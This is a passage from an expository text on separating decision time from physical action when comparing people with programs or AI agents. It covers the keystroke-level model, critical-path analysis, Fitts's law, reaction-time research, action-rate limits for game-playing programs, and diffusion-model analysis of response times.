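M covers much less than the time people spend on judgment. Kieras describes it as routine thinking, such as remembering a file name or finding something on the screen, and explicitly excludes problem solving. MIT's course text applies the model only to decisions that practice has made automatic, not to those that follow a conscious rule or involve an unfamiliar problem, such as working out why a car won't start.

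Card, Moran and Newell also leave out the time a user needs to understand what to do and choose a method, which they call acquisition time. In their experiment this averaged 1.8 seconds when users read the instruction from a marked-up page, and 4.0 seconds when they also had to find the place on the screen. When users have to work out the next step themselves, it takes about 5 to 30 seconds in routine design work and longer in creative writing. The clerk's decision about whether someone left December out on purpose is part of acquisition time, so adding more Ms would be the wrong way to account for it.

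Even the routine pauses shrink with repetition. In a separate experiment, one experienced user rearranged the same sentence 1,100 times, always by the same method. On her first attempt without an error, her pauses added up to 104% of the mental time the model predicted. By attempt 527, they had fallen to 35%. She needed less time to prepare each step, but her choices had not improved, since the method was fixed. A researcher who lets people practise the controls before a test can expect shorter pauses for the same reason, although few participants will practise one task 500 times.

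### Timing the spreadsheet task

Suppose the clerk corrects the totals in columns B and C, checks the other columns and leaves a short note for her colleagues. In this invented example, people take 180 seconds on average, and the recordings show the following counts.

| Action | Count | Time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses | 60 | 0.28 s | 16.8 s |
| Pointer movements | 12 | 1.1 s | 13.2 s |
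| Button presses and releases | 24 | 0.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Hand movements | 6 | 0.4 s | 2.4 s |
| **All physical action** | | | **34.8 s** |
| Mental preparation | 15 | 1.35 s | 20.25 s |
| **Everything in the model** | | | **55.05 s** |

The model accounts for 55 of the 180 seconds and leaves about 125 unexplained. If key presses and pointer movements took no time and nothing else changed, people would need 180 − 34.8 = 145.2 seconds, making them 180 / 145.2 = 1.24 times as fast. A program that finished the task in 60 seconds would be three times as fast as the people, and the time they spend on key presses and pointer movements could account for only a small part of that difference.

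The 125 seconds, however, include more than judgment. People also read the figures and notes, search for the right cell, undo mistakes and wait for the accounts system to load. Two clerks who make equally good decisions could differ by a minute because one reads slowly or has to reopen the accounts page. Some judgment may also fall outside the 125 seconds, since a clerk can decide about December while moving her hand to the mouse.

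The estimate depends on typing speed, which an evaluator may not know. The next table changes only the time per key press.

| Typist or text | Time per key | Physical action | Unexplained | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert typist | 0.12 s | 25.2 s | 134.6 s | 1.16 times |
| Average typist | 0.28 s | 34.8 s | 125.0 s | 1.24 times |
| Typing complex codes | 0.75 s | 63.0 s | 96.8 s | 1.54 times |
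| Person unfamiliar with the keyboard | 1.20 s | 90.0 s | 69.8 s | 2.00 times |

For anyone who types ordinary text reasonably well, physical action remains a small part of the task. This is less certain for formulas, which are more like complex codes than prose, and it is false for people who have to hunt for each key. Typing speed is easy to measure. Card, Moran and Newell gave each participant five one-minute typing tests, and an evaluator could do the same with formulas instead of prose. The model's own error matters little compared with differences in typing speed, since 21% of 55 seconds is about 12 seconds either way.

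Kieras's yellow pad heuristic separates working out an answer from entering it. The designer assumes that the user has already done the thinking and written the results on a pad, and then counts only the steps needed to enter them. An evaluator can test this by writing the finished repair on a real pad and timing clerks as they carry it out. If they took 90 seconds instead of the predicted 55, the model would have missed 35 seconds of searching, hesitation or correction unrelated to diagnosing the fault.

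### When actions overlap

Adding up the times assumes that people do one thing after another. Card, Moran and Newell allow one exception. If the computer takes two seconds to respond and the user spends 1.35 of them preparing the next step, only the remaining 0.65 seconds count as waiting. Kieras adds that experienced users can look for an icon while reaching for the mouse, and he drops the M in such cases. These corrections are enough for simple editing, but not for work in which people listen, talk, read and type at the same time.

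Critical-path analysis, a technique from project management, accounts for actions that overlap. The analyst lists the actions, how long each takes, and which ones have to finish before others can start. The longest chain of dependent actions, the critical path, determines how long the whole task takes. Only speeding up actions on that path can save time.

In an invented telephone call, a customer needs five seconds to read out a 14-digit card number. The operator types each digit as she hears it, at 0.28 seconds per key, and the system then takes one second to check the number. These times add up to 5 + 3.92 + 1 = 9.92 seconds. But she types the first 13 digits while the customer is still talking, so the critical path consists of the speech, the last digit and the check, or 5 + 0.28 + 1 = 6.28 seconds. An operator who typed twice as fast would save only 0.14 seconds. An extra key press after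 the check would add the full 0.28 seconds.

*Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) applied this reasoning to real telephone calls. In the late 1980s the American telephone company NYNEX was considering new workstations for operators who handled calls such as those charged to a card, and expected them to save time. Critical-path models of typical calls on the old and new equipment predicted that calls would take about 3% longer on the new workstation. In a four-month field trial covering 72,450 calls, they took about 4% longer, a difference that would have cost the company almost $2 million a year. A simple count of key presses would have wrongly favoured the new workstation, because it saved key presses early in the call, when the operator would have been waiting for something else anyway, but added one near the end, when she was not waiting.

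If some of the clerk's physical actions in the spreadsheet example overlap with her reading or thinking, removing them saves less than 34.8 seconds, so 1.24 is an upper limit on the speed-up for these operator times. The modelled actions also take up less than 55 seconds of elapsed time, which leaves more time unexplained. In a fast game, where players plan the next move while carrying out the last one, simply adding up the action times could badly overstate how much physical actions slowed them down. An evaluator needs time-stamped recordings to see which actions overlap, and even those won't show when someone was thinking.

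### Measuring people and an AI agent on the same tasks

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the keystroke-level model to AI agents. In *Beyond Task Completion*, they compared an agent with six experienced programmers on 84 tasks in 15 terminal programs, which run in a text window and take commands mainly from the keyboard. Benchmarks of computer use such as OSWorld record whether an agent completes a task, but Hu and colleagues also wanted to know how much effort each program took to use. They hoped an agent could stand in for human testers.

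Their model, Agent-KLM, describes the agent's effort with two numbers. Interpretation cost is the number of reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a language model generates while working out what to do. Operation cost is the number of key events, with Shift and Ctrl counted separately as in the original model. For people, the researchers counted key events the same way and used time on the task instead of tokens. In the main comparison, the agent used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, received the screen as plain text and attempted each task three times. The results for people come from their first attempts.

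| Measure | People | Agent | Rank correlation across tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 76.4% | 82.9% | 0.35 (−0.03 to 0.57) |
| Interpretation | 57.3 s | 18,290 tokens | 0.62 (0.20 to 0.75) |
| Operation | 43.5 key events | 34.1 key events | 0.77 (0.46 to 0.88) |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the tasks fall in the same order for people and for the agent, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Success rates look similar overall, but on five tasks the agent usually succeeded and people usually failed, and on six the reverse was true. Effort matched better than success did. The agent tended to use more tokens on tasks that took people longer, and to need many key presses on tasks where people needed many. The pattern was similar when Hu and colleagues used a smaller model or gave the agent the screen in a different form, although all the models came from DeepSeek.

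An evaluator cannot separate speed from judgment by subtracting the agent's figure for interpretation from the human one, because the human figure is in seconds, the agent's is in tokens, and there is no set conversion between them. Converting tokens to seconds would not help, since a server twice as fast would halve the agent's time without changing its decisions. Hu and colleagues therefore compare only how the tasks rank on each measure. A matching order can show that the same tasks are demanding for both people and the agent, but not which of them decides better.

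The name "interpretation" is also misleading for people, because their figure covers all the time from the first screen to submitting the task, including time spent pressing keys. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not isolate mental effort. As a rough estimate, at the original keystroke-level model's 0.28 seconds per key, 43.5 key events take about 12 seconds, or a fifth of the 57.3 seconds. Instant typing would therefore have made these people at most 1.27 times as fast, close to the figure for the invented spreadsheet task. The true share is probably smaller, since many of the key events were arrow and other navigation keys, which people can press repeatedly faster than they type text.

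Key events have the same unit for people and the agent, but the difference between 43.5 and 34.1 is still hard to interpret. Navigation keys made up 42.4% of what people pressed and 14.2% of what the agent sent, and deletions made up 8.2% and 0.9%, respectively. The agent mostly typed text or commands, whereas people moved through the screen step by step and corrected themselves more. Fewer key presses could reflect better planning or a different habit.

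Task times differed between the six people by much more than key presses could explain. One person averaged 206 seconds and 50 key events per task, and another averaged 45 seconds and 72 key events. At the standard rate, the slower person spent about 14 seconds on key presses and the faster one about 20. That leaves 192 and 25 seconds for everything else, an almost eightfold difference. The slower person also succeeded on more tasks, 79% compared with 62%, but slower people did not always do better. The fastest participant averaged 32 seconds and succeeded on 83% of tasks.

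The correlation of 0.62 may also be partly due to the length of the tasks. A task with many steps takes people longer and makes the agent generate more tokens, even if no single step is hard to understand. Failed attempts count too, so a task on which most people gave up quickly would look easy to interpret. Hu and colleagues recorded the time of every key press, so one could subtract the estimated typing time from each task, divide the rest by the number of steps and check whether the order of the tasks still matches the agent's. The remaining pauses would still include both reading the screen and deciding what to do, with no way to separate them.

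## Measuring the limits of human reaction and movement

The standard times in the keystroke-level model are averages for office work. They are too coarse for a game in which a quarter of a second decides a fight, or for slowing a program to a person's pace. Researchers in motor control, who study how the brain prepares and guides movement, measure shorter intervals directly. An evaluator can use their results to give a program a reaction delay, a minimum time for each action, or an error in its aim.

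### Reacting and choosing

Simple reaction time is how long someone takes to make one known response to one known signal. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (2015), Woods, Wyma and colleagues asked 1,469 New Zealanders aged 18 to 65 to press a mouse button whenever a bull's eye appeared on a screen. Participants took 231 milliseconds on average. The monitor and mouse accounted for about 18 of those milliseconds, leaving 213 for the person. Reaction time increased by only about half a millisecond per year of age.

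Other large studies of the same ability report averages from 233 to 397 milliseconds. Woods and colleagues attribute part of this spread to computers, which can add as much as 100 milliseconds. An evaluator who sets a program's reaction time from the literature may therefore include delay from another study's equipment. Measuring people on the equipment they will use in the comparison avoids this.

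Most tasks offer more than one possible response. *Information Theory and Cognition* describes an experiment from 1885 in which Merkel had people rest their fingers on ten keys and lift the one that matched a numeral. In the 1950s William Hick and Ray Hyman showed that reaction time in such tasks grows with the logarithm of the number of options. For N equally likely options, the Hick–Hyman law is:

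reaction time = c + d log₂ N

The logarithm counts doublings, so going from two options to four, or from four to eight, adds one unit, called a bit. *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* cites a review of nine studies of young people in which c was 270 milliseconds and d was 27 milliseconds per bit. With those values, a response takes 297 milliseconds with two options and 351 with eight. Awkward pairings of lights and buttons increase d. In a pilot experiment with six people, d rose from 31 to 68 milliseconds per bit when they had to press the button opposite the light instead of the one beside it.

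The law also covers signals that are not equally likely, if log₂(1/p) replaces log₂ N, where p is the probability of the signal. At 27 milliseconds per bit, people would take 81 milliseconds longer to respond to a signal with a one in sixteen chance of appearing than to one with a one in two chance.

Some exceptions to the rule that more choices slow reactions matter for games. *Effects of directional uncertainty on visually-guided joystick pointing*, by Berryhill, Kveraga and Hughes, reports that people pointing a joystick at a target slowed down only slightly as the number of possible locations rose from two to eight. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites studies in which well-trained people were no slower with more choices. Reaction time can depend much more on what a person has to work out before moving than on the number of options. According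 to *Preparation of Movement* (Haith and Bestmann, 2018), people need 200 to 250 milliseconds to start reaching for a visible target, but 500 to 700 when they first have to decode letters that stand for a movement.

People spend most of the extra time in these harder tasks choosing, so a delay meant to represent perception and movement should not include it. A program also takes time to choose, and an evaluator who counts its computing time and then adds a Hick–Hyman delay counts the time for choosing twice. The reaction time to an obvious target is a better basis for the delay, although it also includes something other than perception and movement.

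### Distance and precision

Once a movement has started, its duration depends mainly on how far it must go and how precisely it must end. Fitts (1954), in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System in Controlling the Amplitude*, had 16 men tap two metal plates alternately with a stylus, varying the width of the plates and the distance between them. The time per tap rose from 180 milliseconds for the widest and closest plates to 731 for the narrowest and farthest. A stylus 16 times as heavy raised the longest time only to 781 milliseconds, so strength was not the main limit.

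MacKenzie (2018), in *Fitts' Law*, recommends this version of the formula:

movement time = a + b log₂(D/W + 1)

D is the distance to the target, W is the target's width, and the logarithm is the difficulty of the movement in bits. The constants a and b depend on the person and the device.

Suppose a is 0.1 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds per bit, and a player moves the pointer 960 pixels to a button 64 pixels wide. D/W is 15, so the difficulty is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, and the movement takes 0.1 + 0.15 × 4 = 0.7 seconds. The player could make about 86 such movements a minute, even without stopping to click. These values of a and b are assumed, and the three published pairs for pointing listed in MIT's course text give 0.7, 1.2 and 1.7 seconds for the same movement, so it is better to measure a and b for the people and mouse used in the evaluation.

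People tap much faster when they don't have to hit an exact spot. Fitts cites an older experiment in which people tapped 4.6 to 6 times a second, almost regardless of how far they moved. The next table compares this rate with pointer movements under the assumed constants.

| Action | Time each | Most per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Tap without aiming | 0.17–0.22 s | 276–360 |
| Move 64 pixels to a target 64 pixels wide | 0.25 s | 240 |
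| Move 960 pixels to a target 64 pixels wide | 0.70 s | 86 |
| Move 960 pixels to a target 16 pixels wide | 0.99 s | 61 |

Players of strategy games usually measure speed by the number of commands they issue, in actions per minute (APM), and the simplest way to slow a program is to cap its APM. A cap of 300 is about as fast as a person can tap one key repeatedly. But it would also let the program make 300 long, precise clicks a minute, at least three and a half times as many as the player in the example. A cap of 86 would prevent this, but it would also stop the program from tapping a key as fast as people do. No single cap works for both, because a tap and a precise click each count as one action.

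Counting the time each action takes solves this. In one minute, 150 key taps of 0.2 seconds each take 30 seconds, which leaves enough time for 42 of the long pointer movements. If players tap with one hand while pointing with the other, the actions overlap, as when the telephone operators typed while the customer spoke, so each hand needs its own limit.

### Why faster movements are less accurate

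A program could keep within all these times and still have an unfair advantage if every click landed exactly where it aimed. People's movements scatter, and they scatter more when they hurry. In 1998 Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed an explanation based on signal-dependent noise. The nerve signals that drive the muscles vary randomly, and the variation grows with the signal's strength. Moving the same distance in less time takes stronger signals, so the hand ends up farther from the target on average. Wolpert Lab's *Motor planning* gives the spread of darts around a bullseye as an example of this noise.

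The argument depends on noise increasing with signal strength. If the noise were the same for weak and strong signals, errors would build up during the movement, so the quickest movement would be the most accurate. Harris and Wolpert simulated an arm with signal-dependent noise and looked for the quickest movement that would hit a target 95% of the time. The durations followed Fitts's law, which the researchers had not built into the simulation.

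Noise in the muscles' signals is probably only part of the explanation. *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling reveals that motor planning variability contributes to the speed-accuracy tradeoff* presents brain recordings from monkeys reaching for large and small targets, which suggest that the movement plan also varies. MIT's course text instead explains the law by visual correction. The hand covers most of the distance, the eyes detect the remaining error, and the next correction removes most of it. Each round takes about 240 milliseconds, so a 0.7-second movement has time for nearly three rounds.

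The scatter is easy to measure, so an evaluator does not have to settle which explanation is right. MacKenzie notes that Fitts's law assumes landing points follow a bell curve and about 4% of them miss, which happens when the target is 4.133 standard deviations wide. For the 64-pixel button, the standard deviation is 64 / 4.133, or about 15.5 pixels. A program that takes 0.7 seconds over the movement should therefore get a random error with that standard deviation.

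If the program moves faster, its error has to grow. In 0.55 seconds, the assumed constants allow only 3 bits, which corresponds to a target 960 / 7 = 137 pixels wide and a standard deviation of 33 pixels. With that much scatter, about a third of the clicks would miss the 64-pixel button. The calculation assumes that the same formula holds when people hurry, which is only approximately true, but it does subject the program to a tradeoff between speed and accuracy like the one a player faces.

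### Movements are ready before they start

Reaction time seems to be the time the brain needs to prepare a movement. To test this, researchers use the forced-response method, which makes people move at a set moment whether or not they are ready. Adrian Haith, Jina Pakpoor and John Krakauer began by asking ten people to reach for one of eight possible targets as soon as it appeared. The average reaction time was 212 milliseconds.

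The same people then heard four evenly spaced tones on each trial and had to start moving on the fourth. The target appeared at a random time in the last 300 milliseconds before that tone, so the researchers controlled how long people had to prepare. On some trials no target appeared and people still had to move, which discouraged them from waiting for it. People moved in a roughly random direction when they had very little time to prepare, and toward the target when they had more. The researchers used the point where accuracy rose to estimate that a movement was ready after about 130 milliseconds on average. People had therefore been waiting about 78 milliseconds longer than they needed to, over a third of their reaction time.

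Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2022), in *Age-related increases in reaction time result from slower preparation, not delayed initiation*, repeated the experiment with 54 people aged 21 to 80. Movements were ready after 195 milliseconds on average, but people normally started them after 290. Older people took longer to prepare, but the gap between being ready and starting did not grow with age. It averaged 94 milliseconds and ranged from 39 to 156 across individuals.

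Haith and his colleagues think that people wait because they cannot time the start of a movement precisely. They propose that the brain prepares a movement and decides when to start it by separate processes, so someone who tries to start at the earliest possible moment will sometimes start too soon. A second experiment supports this. When a deadline gradually fell to 186 milliseconds, people cut their average reaction time to 146 milliseconds, but their errors rose from 3% to 24%. The researchers had predicted each person's error rate closely from the forced trials. *Early and Unintentional Release of Planned Motor Actions* also suggests that a movement can be ready before it starts. In its experiments, a startling noise could set off a prepared movement as much as 1.5 seconds before the person meant to make it.

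Weinberg objected that people take longer over harder tasks, so the start of a movement must depend at least partly on how far its preparation has progressed. Haith, Pakpoor and Krakauer reply in *Response to Weinberg Journal Club* that this confuses making a decision with preparing the movement that expresses it. In their view, the brain keeps a suitable movement ready while the decision is still changing, and starts it once the person commits. They also cite a study by Resulaj and colleagues of harder decisions, in which non-decision time (the part of a response not spent on choosing) was 82 milliseconds longer when people chose when to respond than when they had to respond at a set time. This is strikingly close to 78 milliseconds, though the match could be a coincidence.

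An observed reaction time includes a delay due to caution, so it is longer than the minimum time a person needs to prepare a movement. People can reduce that delay when a task rewards speed. If one group reacts 30 milliseconds faster than another, its members may simply be taking more risks.

A program that always acts correctly after 130 milliseconds is faster than any of these results would justify. That figure is an average, so about half of the movements people start at that point are not ready. One typical participant, whose usual reaction time was 201 milliseconds, could reach reliably for the right target at about 170. Most of that person's apparent delay was a safety margin. An evaluator could give a program the usual human delay with the usual low error rate, or a shorter delay with the higher error rate people have at that speed.

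### Turning measurements into limits

The choice of whose limits to use depends on the claim. Average adults suit a claim about ordinary people but are too slow for a claim about champions. Individual averages in the New Zealand study had a standard deviation of 27 milliseconds, so a person two standard deviations faster than the mean would react in about 160 milliseconds after the correction for equipment. Combining the fastest reaction from one person, the best aim from another and the quickest fingers from a third may produce limits that no single person matches. It is better to measure everything on the same people, preferably the ones who provide the human baseline.

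A single average also doesn't show how much each person varies. In the same study, one person's reaction times typically had a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. If a game gives players 250 milliseconds to block an attack, a program with a fixed delay of 213 milliseconds will always block in time. A person with the same average would be late for about 18% of the attacks, assuming the times follow a bell curve. Drawing the program's delay for each attack from the person's measured times, including the slow ones, removes this advantage.

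How fast people can act depends on how long they have to keep it up. The men in Fitts's experiment tapped for 15 seconds and then rested for 55, so their times reflect short bursts and may overstate how fast people can move during an hour of play. A limit on the average rate can still allow bursts that are too fast. A program capped at 300 actions a minute could do nothing for 50 seconds and then issue all 300 in the last ten, at 30 a second. An evaluator needs one limit for a second or two and another for several minutes, both based on recordings of people doing the whole task.

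Anticipation is the hardest factor to account for, because it lets people act sooner than any reaction could. Woods and colleagues did not count button presses within 110 milliseconds of the signal as reactions, but they probably still counted some lucky guesses, since people who made more false presses also had shorter average reaction times. In the forced-response experiments, people learned to move almost exactly on the fourth tone because they could predict when it would come. A skilled player who knows where an opponent is about to appear can similarly fire just as the opponent comes into view.

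People often act within 200 milliseconds of an event because they predicted it, and a rule that bars a program from acting that soon would prevent it from doing the same. A better rule for comparing judgment is to show the program the game as it was 200 milliseconds ago and let it act at any time. It can then fire early if it predicts the opponent's move, and it wastes a shot if it is wrong. This rule is better because knowing what is likely to happen next is a large part of skill. However, a program that can calculate exactly where a moving object will be in 200 milliseconds loses almost nothing from the delay, so the evaluator should also include events that nobody could predict and check that the program responds to them no sooner than people do.

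## Separating decision time from the rest of a response

Researchers usually measure reaction and pointing times with tasks that leave people little to decide. When a task does require a decision, the measured time combines seeing, choosing and moving. Psychologists have tried to separate these parts since the 1860s, at first by comparing average times on different tasks and later with models that also use people's errors. For quick, repeated choices between two options, these models can help show whether one person is slower than another because she finds the choice harder, is more careful, or needs longer to see and move.

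### Comparing average times

The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders compared how long people took to make one known response with how long they took when they had to choose between responses. *Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) quotes his plan to insert "some new components of mental action" into a task and see how much longer people needed. Suppose the railway dispatcher takes 250 milliseconds to press a single key when a train appears, and 400 milliseconds to press one of two keys depending on the train's destination. The difference, 150 milliseconds, is the estimated time for choosing.

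This is correct only if the two tasks differ by a single added process. *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series* states this assumption explicitly, and the dispatcher's tasks probably don't meet it. With only one key, she can prepare her finger before the train appears and ignore the destination. With two keys, she has to read the destination, choose, and then prepare the right finger, and she may also slow down because she can now make a mistake. The 150 milliseconds include the effects of all these differences.

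In the 1960s the American psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed a method that doesn't require removing any process from the task. The researcher changes two features of the task and checks whether their effects on the average response time add up. Suppose a blurred display slows the dispatcher by 60 milliseconds and a complicated timetable slows her by 200. If both together slow her by 260, they probably affect separate stages, one after the other. If they slow her by 350, they probably affect at least one stage in common.

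*The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (Sternberg, 2013) discusses an experiment in which 20 people named the colour of printed words. Paler colours slowed them down, and so did words that named a different colour, such as "red" in green ink. The two delays added together, which is consistent with people identifying the colour in one stage and dealing with the conflicting word in another.

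The additive-factors method, as psychologists call it, also depends on an assumption. According to *Parallel effects of memory set activation and search on timing*, the prediction of additive effects holds if each feature influences only one of two processes that occur in sequence. Even then, the method does not give the length of any stage. The 60 milliseconds are the time the blur adds, not the total time the dispatcher needs to read the display. An evaluator can still use the method as a check. If larger buttons save people as much time on hard decisions as on easy ones, the time spent using the buttons is probably separate from the time spent deciding.

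Neither method can distinguish a quick thinker from a careless one, because anyone can lower her average time by guessing more often.

### The diffusion model

The diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, explains response times and errors together. Suppose the dispatcher chooses between a left and a right track. As she looks at the train's destination, she accumulates evidence for one track or the other. The evidence is noisy, so the running total fluctuates, but on average it moves toward the correct answer. She responds when the total reaches the boundary for either track. If noise carries it to the wrong boundary, she makes an error.

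*The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) reviews how researchers use this model to translate accuracy and response times into components of a decision. The model has four main parameters. The drift rate is the average speed at which evidence accumulates toward the correct answer, and it depends on both the person and the difficulty of the choice. Boundary separation is the distance between the boundaries for the two answers, and it is larger for a cautious person. The starting point is where accumulation begins, and it is closer to the boundary for one answer when a person expects that answer. Non-decision time covers taking in the display and making the movement, and the model adds it to the time the evidence takes to reach a boundary.

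The next table shows how three of these parameters affect the results when the total starts halfway between the boundaries. Researchers usually set the amount of noise to 0.1, which fixes the units for drift and boundary separation.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift 0.10, boundary 0.14, non-decision time 0.30 s | 80.2% | 0.72 s | 0.33 s |
| Drift raised to 0.20 | 94.3% | 0.61 s | 0.23 s |
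| Boundary raised to 0.20 | 88.1% | 1.06 s | 0.58 s |
| Non-decision time raised to 0.40 s | 80.2% | 0.82 s | 0.33 s |

Response times usually bunch at the fast end, with a long tail of slow ones. A higher drift rate shortens the tail and reduces errors. A wider boundary also reduces errors but lengthens the tail. A longer non-decision time delays every response by the same amount and leaves accuracy unchanged.

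Moving the starting point closer to one boundary makes that answer faster and more likely, and the other slower and less likely. With the parameters in the first row, the total starts 0.07 from each boundary. If it starts 0.02 closer to the "right" boundary, accuracy rises to 89% for trains that belong on the right and falls to 67% for those that belong on the left. Correct "right" answers take 0.62 seconds on average, and correct "left" answers take 0.80.

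In 2001 Ratcliff, Anjali Thapar and Gail McKoon found that older people were slower than younger ones at a simple visual task, but slightly more accurate. In the fitted model, the difference came from wider boundaries and about 50 milliseconds of extra non-decision time. Drift was about the same in both groups, so the older people's slower responses did not mean they were worse at the task.

### Calculating the parameters

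Fitting the full diffusion model requires a lot of data and specialised software. In 2007 Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Han van der Maas and Raoul Grasman published a simpler version, EZ-diffusion, that needs only three numbers: the proportion of correct answers (P), and the mean (M) and variance (V) of the correct response times. As *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains, it assumes that people have no bias toward either answer and that the parameters stay the same from one trial to the next. With s for the amount of noise, and P above one half, the equations are:

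L = ln(P / (1 − P))

drift rate v = s × [L × (P²L − PL + P − ½) / V]^(1/4)

boundary separation a = s²L / v

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × (1 − e^(−va/s²)) / (1 + e^(−va/s²))

non-decision time = M − mean decision time

Suppose a person is right 80.2% of the time, and her correct answers take 0.723 seconds on average with a variance of 0.112 seconds squared. With s at 0.1, the calculation goes as follows:

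1. L = ln(0.802 / 0.198) = 1.399.
2. The expression in square brackets is 1.399 × 0.0799 / 0.112 = 0.998. Its fourth root is 0.999, so drift is about 0.100.
3. Boundary separation is 0.01 × 1.399 / 0.0999, or about 0.140.
4. The last fraction in the formula for decision time equals 2P − 1, or 0.604. Mean decision time is therefore (0.140 / 0.200) × 0.604, or about 0.423 seconds.
5. Non-decision time is 0.723 − 0.423 = 0.300 seconds.

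The formulas use the mean response time only in the last step, so a monitor that delays every response by 50 milliseconds adds 50 milliseconds to non-decision time and changes nothing else. Delays that vary are a bigger problem. If this person's hand movements varied with a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds, independently of her decisions, the variance would rise to 0.1345. The formulas would then give a decision time of 0.464 seconds, which would wrongly include 41 milliseconds of seeing and moving.

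Units can also cause errors. *The EZ-Diffusion Model*, an online calculator, carries a warning that converting a variance from milliseconds squared to seconds squared requires dividing by a million, not a thousand. Dividing by a thousand here would give a non-decision time of about −12.7 seconds.

The spread of response times can reveal differences that averages hide. These four invented dispatchers all take 0.723 seconds on average.

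| Dispatcher | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Drift | Boundary | Non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80.2% | 0.335 s | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.300 s |
| Ben | 94.3% | 0.226 s | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.413 s |
| Cara | 73.1% | 0.186 s | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.492 s |
| Dev | 80.2% | 0.171 s | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.507 s |

Ben extracts evidence twice as fast as Ana, but he is slower to see or move, which cancels the time he gains. Cara extracts evidence at the same rate as Ana, decides sooner on less of it, and is also slower to see or move. Dev has the same accuracy and mean time as Ana, so an ordinary report would not distinguish them. Only the smaller spread in his times suggests that he is better at the choice itself and slower at everything else.

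### Skill at action games

Green, Pouget and Bavelier (2010), in *Improved probabilistic inference as a general learning mechanism with action video games*, concluded that action game players had become better at using uncertain evidence, both in a task with images and in one with sounds. Their diffusion analysis of the visual task, which involved detecting motion, found that players had a higher drift rate and less caution than other people, but were no faster at making the response movement.

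Later training experiments did not support the idea that games cause this advantage. In *Action video games do not improve the speed of information processing* (2014), people practised either an action game or a slower cognitive game in five supervised sessions, and a second experiment added a group that played no game. All groups improved at a perceptual task by similar amounts. Five sessions may be too few, or people with high drift rates may be more likely to take up action games. Comparing existing players with non-players cannot distinguish these explanations.

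It is also uncertain how much of the difference in response times between video game players and other people comes from decision time. In *Visual short-term memory for coherent motion in video game players*, a diffusion analysis attributed most of the difference to non-decision time, though the groups' non-decision times did not differ significantly. *Level up the brain!* (2026) reports that 28 players of action games averaged 930 milliseconds on a moving-dots task with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 1,120 milliseconds and 93.0% for 19 other people. Putting these averages and the reported standard deviations (430 and 490 milliseconds) into the EZ formulas attributes about 64 of the 190 milliseconds between the groups to deciding and 126 to the rest of the response. This is only a rough guide, because the formulas are meant for one person at a time and the standard deviations seem to pool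 answers from different people. The groups also differed in sex, as four of the 28 players were women, compared with 12 of the 19 others.

### A blinded test

Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, tested whether experts could identify such differences without being told where they were. Twenty students judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, in 18 blocks of 156 trials. The researchers varied how easy the motion was to see, told the students to be fast or accurate, and in some blocks made one direction twice as common as the other. They then assembled 14 data sets, each with two conditions. Seventeen teams, each using a different method, had to say whether the conditions in each set differed in ease, caution, bias or non-decision time, and in which direction.

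On average, the teams got 71% of their 56 answers right. A team that always answered "no difference" would have scored 52%, because the researchers had changed nothing in 29 of the 56 cases. The best team scored 84% with EZ2, an extension of EZ-diffusion that allows for bias. Teams using simple versions of the diffusion model averaged 74%, and those using full versions averaged 73%. Two teams that fitted no model, and relied on summary statistics and their experience with such models, averaged 74%.

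When the researchers had told students to be accurate, most of the diffusion analyses correctly found more caution but also wrongly reported a longer non-decision time. An evaluator who used that result to adjust a human baseline would mistake part of the students' deliberation for movement time and remove it. Without the answers about non-decision time, seven of the ten diffusion analyses scored above 80% and the best reached 93%, although Dutilh and colleagues chose this way of scoring after they had seen the results.

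Other teams used a rival model, the linear ballistic accumulator, in which evidence for each option builds up separately. This model often led them to make a different mistake. They concluded that the task had become easier when students had only become more careful, which would confuse caution with judgment. These teams averaged 66%.

Some of these answers may not have been mistakes. Students who want to be accurate might check the button before they press it, or try harder. If extra caution lengthens non-decision time, the simple diffusion analyses were right 83% of the time and the rival model only 56%. If it makes people process the dots better, the rival model's score rises to 76%. The experiment can't show which is true. The researchers also never deliberately changed non-decision time, so the test shows how often analysts report a difference that may not exist, but not whether they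 would detect a real one, such as the delay from a slow mouse.

In *Non-Decision Time*, Bompas, Sumner and Hedge (2024) directly measured the delay in seeing and moving, defined as the part of a response during which a competing image has no effect. In 11 data sets from people and monkeys, this delay depended on the brightness, colour and size of the image, but not on attention or deliberate slowing. Non-decision times fitted with three common models, including EZ-diffusion, did not reliably match it for groups or individuals. Published estimates of non-decision time range from zero, which is biologically impossible, to more than a second. An evaluator who needs to know how long people take to move should therefore measure it with reaction and pointing tests, and use the fitted value only as a rough check.

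Drift depends on perception as well as judgment. A dispatcher with poor eyesight takes in evidence slowly from a small display, so her estimated drift rate will be low even if she knows the timetable perfectly. Bompas and colleagues count telling one image from another as part of the decision, and in a moving-dots task it makes up most of the decision. An evaluator should make sure that everyone can read the display easily before using drift to measure judgment.

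### Where the model applies

The standard diffusion model describes quick choices between two options, which people make many times in the same way. Fitting the full model requires about ten errors per condition, so someone who is wrong 5% of the time needs about 200 trials per condition. EZ-diffusion needs fewer trials, but *Sequential Effects on Reaction Time Distributions* mentions concerns that it is especially vulnerable to lapses of attention and fast guesses. Suppose the person in the worked example gives 100 correct answers, but one takes five seconds in total because she is daydreaming. Her estimated drift falls from 0.100 to 0.079, and her estimated non-decision time falls from 0.30 seconds to 0.08.

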